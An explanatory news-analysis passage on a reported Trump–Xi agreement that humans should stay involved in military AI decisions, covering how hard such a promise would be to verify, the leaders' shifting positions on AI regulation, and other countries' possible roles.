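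After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said this had "nothing to do with competition". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks.

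TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They also have not defined what counts as a major military action. Checking compliance would be very difficult, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a target or simply approved what the machine chose. Each government probably wants to keep its own commanders in charge anyway, so the promise requires little sacrifice and may hold without inspectors. It does not limit how powerful either country's models become or how quickly either country builds them.

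The day before Bessent's announcement, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On his return he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations". These positions are compatible if neither country minds the guardrails. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same gathering that the lack of global rules was an "enormous risk", but Canada cannot offer China or the United States much in exchange for restraint.

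Mid-sized countries could gain influence by pooling their computing power to build frontier models, as *Blueprint for multinational AI development* recommends. That would also add another developer that any agreement would have to cover. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.
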